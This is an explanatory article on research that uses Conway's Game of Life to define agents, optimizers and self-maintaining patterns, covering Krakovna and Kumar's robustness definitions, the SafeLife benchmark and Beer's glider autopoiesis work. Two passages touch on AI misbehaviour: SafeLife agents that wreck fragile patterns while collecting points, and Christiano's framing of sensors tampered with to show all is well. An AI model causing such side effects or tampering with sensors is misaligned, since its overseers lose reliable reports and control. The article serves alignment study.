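# Optimizers, agents and boundaries in Conway's Game of Life

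## What is the Game of Life, and why study agents in it?

Conway's Game of Life, or Life, is a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that all update together at each step under one fixed rule. John Horton Conway, a mathematician at Cambridge, devised it. Martin Gardner made it famous in a 1970 magazine column, which he later reprinted with additions in *The Game of Life, Part I* and two further chapters. The game has no players. Someone chooses which cells start out live, and the rule determines everything that follows. In cellular automata, a cell's next state depends only on nearby cells, so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, there is no action at a distance.

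Since 2004, a small number of researchers in artificial life and AI safety have used Life to study agents, which are roughly things that sustain themselves, pursue goals or steer their surroundings. Life's rule doesn't include any of these concepts, so anyone who says a pattern has a goal or a boundary has to define what that means in terms of live and dead cells.

### The rule, and one glider

Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Conway chose these rules after long experiment. Gardner reports that Conway wanted some patterns to seem to grow forever, with no simple proof that any could, and some small starting patterns to change for a long time before dying out or settling down.

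The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five live cells. Here are its first four steps, with # for a live cell:

```
start     step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left, so (1,2) is the live cell in the top row. At the start, (1,2) and (3,1) have one live neighbour each, and both die. The other three live cells have two or three and survive. Two dead cells, (2,1) and (4,2), have exactly three live neighbours and become live. The dead cell at (2,2) touches all five live cells, which is too many, so it stays dead.

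In the second step, (2,1) dies with one live neighbour and (3,2) dies with four, while (3,1) and (4,3) become live. The pattern is now a slightly shifted mirror image of the original. Geometers call this a glide reflection, which is how the glider got its name. In the third step, (2,3) and (3,1) die, and (2,2) and (3,4) become live. In the fourth step, (2,2) and (3,3) die, and (2,3) and (4,4) become live.

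The original shape is back, one row lower and one column to the right. None of the five original live cells stayed live throughout. Even (2,3), which is live at the start and the end, was dead at step 3. So a glider "moves" only in the sense that the rule rebuilds the same shape in a new place.

### What else lives on the board

A still life is a pattern that does not change. The simplest is the block, a two-by-two square. It stays the same because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell around it has more than two. An oscillator returns to its starting state in the same place. Three live cells in a row make a blinker, which flips between horizontal and vertical. A spaceship, such as the glider, repeats in a shifted position.

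Guns are oscillators that emit spaceships. Conway had conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and he offered $50 for a proof or disproof. William Gosper's group at MIT won the prize in November 1970 with a gun that fires a glider every 30 steps. An eater is a still life that destroys certain incoming gliders and then returns to its original shape. The standard one has seven live cells.

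A soup is a region of cells set live or dead at random. The word comes from Robert Wainwright, an early enthusiast who filled a 120-by-120 square with 4,800 random live cells and followed it for 450 steps. Over that time the share of live cells fell from a third to a sixth, and 42 short-lived gliders appeared. Ash is what remains after a soup settles, mostly scattered still lifes and oscillators. Very small patterns can leave ash too. The R-pentomino, a clump of five live cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle. It sends out six gliders and leaves behind eight blocks, four beehives (a six-cell still life), four blinkers and three other still lifes.

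Since a cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, no influence can cross the board faster than one cell per step. Conway called this limit the speed of light. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed in *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that the state of a cell after *t* steps depends only on the starting cells at most *t* rows and *t* columns away, a square of (2*t* + 1)² cells. After ten steps, that is 441 cells. Two cells more than 2*t* rows or columns apart share no starting cells, so at step *t* neither can carry any trace of the other's original surroundings. Patterns usually travel well below the speed of light. The glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, a quarter of the speed of light, and Conway proved that no pattern can move diagonally through empty space any faster.

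The rule gives every board exactly one successor, but different boards can have the same successor, so the past cannot be worked out from the present. Gardner gives the example of two five-by-five squares, one empty and one with a single live cell in the centre. The lone cell dies, and after one step the central nine cells of both squares are empty. Someone who sees only the later board cannot tell which of the two came before.

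### Agents with channels and agents made of cells

Most formal theories of agency assume that the agent is separate from its environment, which is not true of an agent in the Game of Life. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is therefore a function from button presses to pictures, and playing well means choosing the input with the best output. Alexei is not in the game, so he never has to model himself or worry that the game might alter his brain.

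AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each step it sends out an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it requires more computational power than any environment it considers, and no finite pattern on a Life board could carry out its calculation.

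Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. They call agents like her embedded and name four features: an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Any agent in Life would be in Emmy's position. Its sensors and memory would be made of cells, and a glider that flew into either would count as an observation, an injury or both, depending on how one defined those terms.

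Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), call the line between an agent and its environment a Cartesian boundary. Practical AI research mostly avoids the question of where this boundary lies by specifying it in advance. Reinforcement learning, for instance, fixes what the agent observes and which actions it can take. Krakovna and Kumar expect this approach to stop working for highly capable systems, and point out that it can't be used for agents that arise without a designed interface.

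Determinism also makes it hard to judge whether a pattern pursues a goal, because we would like to know what the pattern would do in other circumstances, but a Life board has only one future. Demski and Garrabrant show how this causes a problem for the usual method of evaluating an action *A*, which is to ask how likely a result *B* is given *A*. If *A* is certain not to happen, then *P*(*A*) = 0, and the formula *P*(*B*|*A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*)/*P*(*A*) gives 0/0.

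Asking what a pattern on a Life board would do elsewhere means asking about a different board, which somebody has to specify. Copying a glider's five live cells onto a new board does not produce a glider if the cell in the middle is already live there, because the dead cells in and around a glider are as much a part of it as the live ones. Krakovna and Kumar therefore define an operation that writes a pattern into a new context, using a mask to mark which of the context's cells are overwritten. By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells and a border one cell wide. For a glider, that is 22 cells, 5 live and 17 dead. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, counts a glider the same way in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020). The agreement is reassuring, but the mask is still a choice that the rule of Life does not determine.

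### Two lines of research

The first work on Life in AI safety used an agent that was not embedded. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for reinforcement learning in which an agent walks around a Life board. At each step it can move, or add or remove a live cell next to it. It earns three points for each live cell it creates in a marked goal area, one for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Other patterns, coloured green, earn or lose it no points, but they are fragile, and the test measures whether the agent wrecks them in passing.

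Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by comparing the board the agent leaves behind with the board as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Because some levels contain cells that spawn new life at random, they run each version for 1,000 more steps and average the density of live cells at every location. The side-effect score measures how much change it takes to turn one density map into the other. Moving a live cell a short way adds little to the score, while creating or deleting one adds a full unit. They used proximal policy optimization, a standard method, to train agents to collect points, and tested them on fixed sets of 100 levels, each 26 cells square. The agents learned the tasks but caused large side effects, and a simple impact penalty helped only in limited cases.

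SafeLife uses Life because the effects of one careless move can spread across the board many steps later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses SafeLife for the same reason, contrasting it with earlier hand-made test worlds that had one immediate side effect per level. However, the agent's moves come from outside the Life rule, as if Alexei were using a controller. The agent even freezes the eight cells around it, because a single live cell placed on its own would otherwise die at once. Since the moves are separate from the rule, "doing nothing" is easy to define as letting the rule run without them. This definition doesn't carry over to an agent that is itself a pattern of cells, because it has no separate moves to remove.

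Alex Flint posed the embedded version of the problem in May 2021, in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. He asked whether a pattern in a small corner of a huge random board could determine what the whole board looks like much later, and suggested that an AI built out of cells might be one way to do it. Garrabrant presented his work on factored sets the same month. It uses Life as a worked example of how to work out what comes before what. There are no agents on the board, though he hoped to apply the theory to embedded agents. Later that year, Krakovna and Kumar gave definitions for some of Flint's ideas about optimization.

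In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered observers outside the board rather than an agent on it. In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, imaginary scientists who do not know the rule watch two cells 25 diagonal steps apart. Each cell is live about 0.1% of the time, so by chance the first would be live and the second live exactly 100 steps later about 0.0001% of the time. The scientists see this 0.01% of the time, because gliders sometimes travel from the first cell to the second, which takes 100 steps. The scientists train a model that predicts the readings well, and must then find what inside the model corresponds to a glider, so that they can tell readings caused by gliders from coincidences. The work is intended to apply to AI systems whose sensors might show that all is well because somebody has tampered with them.

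The other line of research is older and comes from biology. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer took the glider as a minimal model of a living individual. He used Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that a living thing is a network of processes that produces itself and its own boundary, a property they called autopoiesis. Ten years later, in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, he sorted everything that can happen to a glider by whether it destroys the glider, and mapped the glider's response to each disturbance it survives. The 2020 paper dealt with how gliders arise, multiply and die out on random boards. Gaul (2025), in a doctoral thesis, has since extended the theory to a wider class of automata with larger neighbourhoods, and from there to a continuous one.

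The two lines of research have had little to do with each other. Alex Altair's *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) lists six items of alignment research that used Life, and none of them is Beer's. Beer asks what it takes for a pattern to persist, whereas Flint, Krakovna and Kumar ask what a pattern can do to the rest of the board. An embedded agent would have to do both, and persisting may well be the harder part, because a stray glider can wreck most machinery on a Life board.

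### Why this automaton

The most common reason to study agents in Life is its simplicity. Its whole physics fits in two sentences, so researchers can write down a proposed definition of "goal" or "boundary" exactly and check it against cases. ARC chose Life over real physics for this reason and expects the same reasoning to carry over to real physics. The philosopher Eric Steinhart similarly argues in *Ontology in the game of life* (2012) that Life makes old problems about the nature of objects unusually clear, and that it is complex enough for solutions to have some chance of scaling up to our universe.

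Altair adds determinism, which makes every experiment repeatable, and locality, which gives the board distances, a speed limit and clumps of cells that behave somewhat like objects. Life can also carry out any computation, so its simple rule does not by itself exclude complicated agents. Part of the attraction is familiarity, since enthusiasts have collected patterns for half a century, and Altair also gives as a reason that Life is fun to play with. *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World* (McCrum and Kee, 2024) reports that nobody has found another rule in the same family whose behaviour seems as rich. Altair nevertheless prefers other automata, mainly because Life cannot be run backwards.

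Flint's less obvious reason is that we are used to people, animals and companies gathering resources and reshaping their surroundings, so we hardly notice how remarkable it is for physics to allow such things. We aren't used to seeing them in Life, so we don't overlook the question of whether its rule permits them. The drawback is a shortage of examples. Krakovna and Kumar's most agent-like case, a "mobile eater" that would roam the board looking for patterns to consume, is hypothetical.

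## How can an optimizer be defined for a pattern on the board?

An optimizer is roughly something that steers the world toward a particular kind of outcome. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint gave a definition that applies to a whole system at once. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, by Krakovna and Kumar, rewrites parts of that definition in terms of cells.

### Flint's definition

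Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. For a ball in a valley, the basin contains every position in the valley, the target is the position at the bottom, and a moderate push only delays the ball's arrival. The system withstands only some kinds of disturbance, because turning the ball into a cube would stop it rolling.

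A capped bottle of water doesn't meet Flint's definition. Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly make the cap an optimizer because it keeps the water in a small region. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. A satellite doesn't meet the definition either, because if something nudges it, it stays in the new orbit.

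Flint describes three ways to measure an optimizing system. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and how large they can be. Duality is how well one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves. A tree is also an optimizing system, since it grows toward full size and can regrow from a cut trunk, but it has no such clear division. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can turn the system into an optimizing system with a different target. Altering a few memory registers could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place.

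All of this is a matter of degree. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier, so the valley with the robot is more robust than the valley alone. But the robot also makes the system fragile in a new way, because one flipped bit in its code might disable it or reverse its goal.

### Krakovna and Kumar's formal version

Krakovna and Kumar first match Flint's examples to patterns in Life. They compare a block to the bottle cap, since it just stays as it is and is easy to destroy. A glider is like the satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old path. They do count an eater as an optimizing system, like the ball in the valley, since various starting boards end with the eater alone. Their hypothetical mobile eater is like the valley with the robot.

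Formally, a pattern is a function that makes every cell of an infinite grid live or dead. The would-be agent is a finite pattern *p*, and its surroundings are another pattern *c*, the context. The mask *m* is a pattern too. Writing *p* into *c*, which Krakovna and Kumar call instantiation, gives the board *c*ₘ(*p*):

*c*ₘ(*p*)(*i*, *j*) = *p*(*i*, *j*) if *m*(*i*, *j*) is true, and *c*(*i*, *j*) otherwise.

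The default mask for the standard eater covers 28 cells. The mask matters only until the board starts running. After that, the definitions don't specify which cells still belong to the agent.

A property *P* is a set of boards. A run of Life achieves *P* if the board is in *P* at some step, and fixes *P* if the board is in *P* at every step from some point on. A lone blinker is horizontal at every other step, so its run achieves "horizontal blinker" but never fixes it. If no board in *P* ever leads to one outside *P*, any run that achieves *P* also fixes it.

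Krakovna and Kumar then define robustness. The pattern *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if, for every *c* in *C*, the run starting from *c*(*p*) achieves *P*. *P* is the target, and the different contexts in *C* take the place of disturbances. The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which *p* is robust for *P*. For a fixed *C*, they call the smallest such *P* the minimal property. They relate it to a behavioural objective, which is the goal a system appears to have from its behaviour in a range of situations.

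The minimal property distinguishes a still life such as a block from an eater. If *C* consists of other still lifes at a safe distance, a block leaves them unchanged, so each context gives a different final board and the minimal property contains as many boards as *C* has contexts. If *C* consists of gliders that an eater can absorb, every context ends with only the eater on the board, so the minimal property contains one board.

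Robustness alone is a weak condition. Every pattern is robust, in all contexts, for the property "a board that began with this pattern in it", because the starting board already qualifies. A glider on an empty board is robust for returning to its original shape in a shifted position, but only in that one context. A pattern looks like an optimizer only if *C* is large and *P* is small.

### How much can an eater absorb?

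Krakovna and Kumar originally wrote that an eater is robust in any context with spaceships heading toward it and nothing else. A reader objected that this was far too generous, and they changed "spaceships" to "gliders". It is still too generous. Here the standard eater, at the lower right, meets a glider on the one lane, or diagonal path, that works:

```
start              step 3             step 4             step 5
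. # . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
. . # . . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . # . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
# # # . . . . .    . . # # . . . .    . . . # . . . .    . . # . . . . .
. . . . . . . .    . # # # . . . .    . # . . . . . .    . . . . . . . .
. . . . # # . .    . . . # # # . .    . . . . . # . .    . . . . # # . .
. . . . # . # .    . . . . # . # .    . . . # # . # .    . . . . # . # .
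. . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .    . . . . . . # .
. . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #    . . . . . . # #
```

At step 4 the eater's upper left corner is dead. At step 5 the corner is alive again, and only one cell of the glider remains. That cell dies at step 6, which leaves the eater alone on the board. If the glider starts one column further to the right, the eater dies too, and the board is empty after six steps.

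The eater doesn't change while it waits, so the result of a collision depends on the glider's lane and direction, not on when it arrives. *Collisions of a glider with common objects*, a page in LifeWiki, an enthusiast-maintained encyclopedia of Life patterns, lists 56 ways for a single glider to hit the standard eater. The eater consumes the glider and recovers in only one of them. In two others, the glider turns into a boat (a five-cell still life) next to the eater. According to LifeWiki's *Eater 1*, the eater can dispose of a pair of gliders this way, because the second glider removes the boat.

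For single gliders, then, the context set shrinks from every glider heading toward the eater to those on one lane out of 56. It can include several gliders on that lane if they are far enough apart, since the eater takes four steps to recover from each hit. It can't include an endless stream, because even if the eater absorbed every glider, more would always be on the way and the board would never contain the eater alone. Anything else in the context has to die out by itself or be something the eater can consume, such as lightweight and middleweight spaceships, blinkers and loaves that reach it in a suitable position.

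Another still life, which Dave Buckingham found in the 1970s, eats gliders on four adjacent lanes but takes longer to recover, according to the Life Lexicon's entry for *eater2*. Commenters on Krakovna and Kumar's post describe a wall of staggered eaters that would stop gliders from one direction on many lanes, but it would fail if two gliders came too close together on the same lane.

The contrast between eater and block is also less clear than the analogy suggests. LifeWiki lists twelve ways a glider from each direction can hit a block. None leaves the block where it was, but two leave only the block, shifted by two cells along one axis and one along the other. Over all four directions, that is 8 lanes out of 48. If a shifted block counts as reaching the target, a block reaches its target from more lanes than an eater does.

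The eater can still reasonably be ranked above the block, because its target is a single board, while the block could end up in any of eight positions. The eater is also ready for another glider on the same lane, whereas the block has moved, so the next glider will hit it differently. But these advantages don't justify calling only the eater an optimizing system.

### Changing a pattern's target

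Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern *p* retargetable for a set *G* of properties if there is one set of contexts *C* such that, for each property *Pᵢ* in *G*, a small change to *p* gives a pattern *pᵢ* that is robust for *Pᵢ* within *C*.

Krakovna and Kumar's first example is a glider gun in the middle of the board. *G* contains one property for each quadrant, consisting of the boards with a glider in that quadrant. Rotating the gun aims it at a different quadrant. This changes many cells but has a short description, so they count it as small in terms of complexity. *C* contains the still lifes that are clear of the gun and all four firing paths.

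The other example is a pattern that implements a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. If the machine computes a function *f*, the target for each input *x* is the set of boards in which the output tape shows *f*(*x*). Writing *x* on the input tape aims the machine at that target, and this change is small by every measure considered.

The gun and the Turing machine each have several targets, but the still lifes in the context never touch either pattern, so both are robust in much the same undemanding way as a glider on an empty board. The gun's targets are also very broad, since "a glider in this quadrant" allows anything on the rest of the board. The eater withstands collisions but has only one target, so none of the examples combines several targets with resistance to collisions.

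Krakovna and Kumar suspect that the two may be hard to combine. A small change is enough to give a retargetable pattern a different target, and a context might make that change. For instance, a glider could retarget the Turing machine by altering its input. They leave open how strong this trade-off is. It presumably depends on whether anything in the context can reach the cells that set the target. A row of eaters protecting the input tape would prevent gliders on the eaters' lanes from retargeting the machine, but would still allow somebody setting up the board to do so.

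### Disturbances from inside and outside

One reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will by definition reach the target. Without the clause, the definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, as Flint acknowledges. The reviewer is right about a single disturbance in Life, because changing some cells at step 50 produces a new board, which either leads to the target or doesn't. But repeated disturbances may keep a system from ever reaching the target even if each one leaves it in the basin, just as a ball in a valley may never come to rest if somebody keeps kicking it.

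Krakovna and Kumar put disturbances into the starting board, so they don't need the clause. For example, a context can contain a glider that will hit the pattern after *k* steps. They call this an embedded perturbation, as opposed to an external one, in which someone changes the board partway through a run. A reply under their post suggests that some external perturbations have no embedded equivalent. This is certainly true in Life, because someone outside can write in a Garden of Eden, a pattern with no predecessor, which no context can produce.

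The two kinds of test can also give different results. If someone deletes one cell of a block, the other three restore it at the next step. The block is therefore robust by that external test, but no glider collision leaves it in place.

The reviewer's larger complaint was that Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. If the definition ignores this, the reviewer argued, the risks from optimization would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different solutions from AI. Krakovna and Kumar's definition partly answers the complaint, since *C* is a collection of different worlds. But an eater learns nothing about its context. Krakovna and Kumar ask whether there are sets of contexts in which a pattern could be robust only by doing something like perception.

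### The empty board and the problem of size

At first, Krakovna and Kumar counted the empty board as an optimizing system. If one or two live cells appear on it, they die immediately and the board is empty again. But every finite pattern has empty space around it, where stray cells die too. By this standard every finite pattern would be an optimizing system, so Krakovna and Kumar withdrew the example.

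A commenter was willing to accept the conclusion. If a stray cell dies far from an eater, one could treat the two as independent optimizing systems, provided that neither can affect the other before the cell dies. That would be a reason to study them separately and would explain why the combination is uninteresting. The formal definition doesn't rule out such cases. For example, a block is robust for the property of being alone on the board, within the set of contexts that contain one distant live cell. One possible fix is to count only contexts whose contents reach the pattern.

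There is also no agreed way to measure the sizes of *C* and *P*. Krakovna and Kumar consider counting the patterns in a set, or averaging the patterns' sizes, measured by the number of live cells or by the smallest rectangle that contains each pattern. They think a measure of complexity may work better, such as the length of the shortest program that describes the set.

Counting contexts doesn't work on an infinite board. A glider can start at any distance from an eater, so a single lane provides infinitely many contexts. Four lanes provide the same infinite number, so by this measure the four-lane eater is no more robust than the ordinary one. The share of lanes a pattern can handle is more informative, but it applies only to gliders. Another commenter suggested taking the logarithm of the number of states, which leads to measuring optimization by entropy.

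### Ordering the states

Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* replaces the target set with an ordering of all possible states. Optimization occurs when a system's state moves up the ordering over time. Any two states must be comparable, though they can tie, and the ordering doesn't specify how much better one state is than another. A target set is a special case with two ranks, one for states in the set and a lower one for states outside it. Altair's examples are space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater and a rocket that brings samples back to Earth, and he recommends Life as a third for readers to try.

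The eater in the diagram shows some of the difficulties. Suppose that boards with fewer live cells rank higher. From the start to step 6, the live cell counts are 12, 12, 12, 14, 10, 8 and 7. The board ends up ranked higher than it started, but its rank falls at step 3. If the glider starts one column to the right, the final board ranks higher still, because the eater dies too.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) discusses the dip. If we require that no step makes things worse, we exclude systems that accept a temporary loss for a later gain. If we look only at the final state, we have to choose when to stop, and if we stopped at step 3 we would count the eater as a failure. We can't average over the steps either, because ranks are not quantities. For the same reason, we can't tell from an ordering alone whether an even chance of the best and third-best states is better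 than some gamble between the second- and fourth-best. Life's rule is deterministic, but this problem with chance still arises if the context is a random soup.

Altair accepts part of this as a distinction between optimization and agency. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), he says that optimization needs only an ordering of states, while an agent also needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to states, to choose between actions with uncertain results.

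Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, also defines an optimizing system by an ordering. Its *Optimization* defines an optimizer as a particular region of the state that is responsible for the optimization. This definition requires states to have some notion of location, as those of a Life board do. An ordering can't generally show which of two runs involves stronger optimization, so Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* would usually add a probability measure or a utility function to compare them.

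Another worry is that, whatever a system does, someone can choose an ordering that ranks the result highest. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says this isn't a serious threat, but that a good definition should deal with it. Testing the pattern in many contexts would help, since an ordering invented to fit one run will often fail on others.

Dovetail also accepts that any system moving toward an attractor is optimizing, even if it does so boringly. In Life this seems to include soups, which tend to settle into ash. Ash makes up a tiny fraction of all possible boards, and disturbing a soup usually just produces different ash. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished proposal, rejects any definition that includes a ball rolling downhill. It proposes looking instead for constraints on the present state that guarantee the system will be in the target region after *t* steps. "There is an eater here"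 is a constraint of this kind, but it guarantees very little, because the rest of the board may contain something that destroys the eater.

### Who chooses the goal?

Researchers who study goal-directedness face similar choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a formal measure of it for causal models and Markov decision processes, the usual setting for reinforcement learning. The measure can test a system against one utility function or a class of them. A Markov decision process includes actions by definition, so anyone modeling a Life pattern as one would first have to decide which cells count as the pattern's actions.

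*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes that measure and concludes that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A high score shows only that a formal model fits the system well. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that we can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, and that whether the description means anything depends on a frame of reference that we choose. In Life, the frame would include the mask, the target and the set of contexts. For example, the ranking of the block and the eater depends on whether a shifted block counts. But once we have chosen the frame, the rule of Life determines whether the pattern is robust.

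Others hope to find goals in a system's own dynamics. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) examines four moving creatures in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. It discusses Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction. To exclude trivial cases such as a ball in a bowl, Heylighen considers only systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium. This condition also excludes Lenia, because Lenia has no explicit energy, and would exclude Life for the same reason. The paper suggests that the shape and complexity of a system's basins might instead separate trivial cases from interesting ones, but leaves open whether these properties are enough for a general measure.

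*A Matter of Time* (2026) looks for a goal that no designer or observer must supply. It describes the most basic biological goal as maintaining the conditions for one's own continued existence. The paper distinguishes systems that only recover after a disturbance from those that can also anticipate one. By that standard, an eater only recovers, because it does not change until a glider reaches it.

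## In what sense does a glider maintain itself?

Krakovna and Kumar don't count a glider as an optimizing system, because a collision can redirect it and it never returns to its old path. For Randall Beer, a glider survives a collision if there is still a glider afterwards, whichever way it is heading. His view is based on autopoiesis, the property by which Maturana and Varela proposed to define living things.

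### Autopoiesis

Scientists usually define life either by its ingredients or by typical characteristics such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, as Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself*. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, an undergraduate thesis that Beer supervised, Gaul (2025) finds both kinds of definition inadequate. A random mixture of the right molecules is not alive, and a mule is alive although it can't reproduce. Maturana and Varela looked instead at how the parts of a living thing depend on one another.

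An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components and its own boundary. The components interact in ways that keep the same processes going. The boundary separates the network from its surroundings, and the network needs it to continue. The standard example is a living cell, whose reactions make both the enzymes they require and the membrane that holds the cell's contents together.

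Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the components and relations it has at a given moment. The structure can change constantly, and the system survives as long as its organization does. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* quotes an early definition according to which a cell persists "under permanent turnover of matter".

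In 1993, Barry McMullin, an engineer at Dublin City University, asked readers of The Observer, an electronic newsletter on autopoiesis, whether a block, a blinker and a glider in Life each had an organization and a boundary, and whether they were autopoietic. Conor Doherty replied in a later issue that the block was more like a rock, since it had nothing like a metabolism, but that the other two were autopoietic "informatically". The editor, Randy Whitaker, disagreed, arguing that such patterns don't produce their own components and that they depend on something else, such as a computer, to keep them going. Beer took up the question in 2004, in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*.

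### From the rule to a network

Beer treats the rule of Life as the physics of the board. This physics gives rise to a simple chemistry whose components are live and dead cell states. A process is one application of the rule to one cell. Its reactants are the states of that cell and its eight neighbours, and its product is the cell's next state. There are four kinds of process: production turns a dead cell live, destruction turns a live cell dead, 1-maintenance keeps a live cell live, and 0-maintenance keeps a dead cell dead.

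This also suggests an answer to Whitaker. If the rule is physics, then the computer that applies it does for a glider what the laws of nature do for a bacterium, and a bacterium can maintain itself without supplying those laws.

These are the processes in the first step of Beer's 22-cell glider, starting from the same shape as in the earlier four-step diagram:

```
? o o o ?      P  production
? o D o o      D  destruction
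o P o M o      M  1-maintenance
o D M M o      o  0-maintenance
o o P o o      ?  outside the glider
```

In every step of the glider's cycle, two of its five live cells die and three stay live, while two of the 17 neighbouring dead cells become live and 15 stay dead.

One process enables another if its product is one of the other's reactants at the next step. For instance, the P on the left produces a live cell. One step later, that cell is one of the three live neighbours that bring the cell below it to life. If we follow all such links for a glider on an otherwise empty board, we return after four steps to the processes we started with, one cell further along the diagonal. Beer published this closed network in 2015, later called it the vacuum glider organization, and uses it to argue that the glider produces itself. The dead cells belong to the network too, and they keep every outside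 cell from touching a live one, so Beer regards them as the boundary.

The glider makes only part of this boundary itself. Four of the glider's 22 cells after the step shown were outside it before: the ? in the second row and three cells just below the diagram. They are dead only because that part of the board was empty. Gaul notes that there is still dispute about whether a network must produce all of its components. If it must, a glider fails the test.

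Beer concluded that blocks and blinkers are also autopoietic. Doherty compared a block to a rock because every process in and around a block is maintenance. But each of the block's live cells would die without the other three, so the processes do depend on one another. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) takes as a working hypothesis that all still lifes, oscillators and spaceships are autopoietic, but acknowledges that there is no formal proof. If this is right, almost everything that lasts on a Life board is autopoietic, so the term does little to distinguish gliders from other lasting patterns.

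### What happens at the edge

The 2015 network applies only to a glider on an empty board. To allow for other surroundings, *An Integrated Perspective on the Constitutive and Interactive Dimensions of Autonomy* (Beer, 2020) introduced partial processes, in which some of the reactants are unknown. The P on the left of the diagram touches one outside cell, the ? in the second row. If that cell is dead, the P has three live neighbours and becomes live. If it is live, the P has four and stays dead. The process could therefore be either production or 0-maintenance, depending on the surroundings.

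Beer replaced the processes at the glider's edge with partial ones and traced every outcome that leaves a glider on the board. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) contains the first printed version of the complete network, which has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes enable nothing further in the network, so they are not part of the closed loop. They correspond to "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves.

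The 352 comes from 16 configurations with 22 cells each. A glider has two forms, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. In the earlier diagram, the start and step 2 are wedges, and steps 1 and 3 are rockets. Each form has two mirror images and four orientations, so the two forms have 16 configurations in total. An undisturbed glider cycles through four of them, two wedges and two rockets. The other 12 belong to gliders heading in the other three directions.

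The network records which processes enable which, but not where they are. But each process fixes the relative positions of nine cells, so an algorithm can fit the processes together and recover the layout of all 16 configurations. Beer and his coauthors then replaced each layout with a point, and each bundle of links between two layouts with an arrow. The result is the interaction graph, which shows which configurations can follow which, and in what surroundings.

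Beer had already found the same graph by brute force in 2014. Only 24 outside cells are close enough to affect a glider's next state, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible arrangements of live and dead cells. He tried them all on one wedge and one rocket, and used symmetry to work out the rest. The agreement shows that the network contains everything needed to predict what a glider does next. The agreement isn't independent evidence that the glider is autopoietic, since both methods apply the same rule to the same cells.

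Most of the arrangements destroy the glider. Those that don't fall into six classes, which Beer named by colour:

| Class | Glider before | Arrangements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Normal step to a rocket |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Same direction, but skips the rocket form |
| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket heading the opposite way |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | The mirror-image rocket, also heading the opposite way |
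| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Normal step to a wedge |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket heading off at a right angle |

Here is an example from the brown class, in which four stray live cells surround a glider that is moving down and to the right:

```
start            step 1
# . # . . #      . . . . . .
. . . # . .      . . . # . .
. # # # . #      . . # # . .
. . . . . #      . . # . # .
```

After one step the strays are gone, and the board contains only a rocket moving up and to the left.

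### What a glider can "know"

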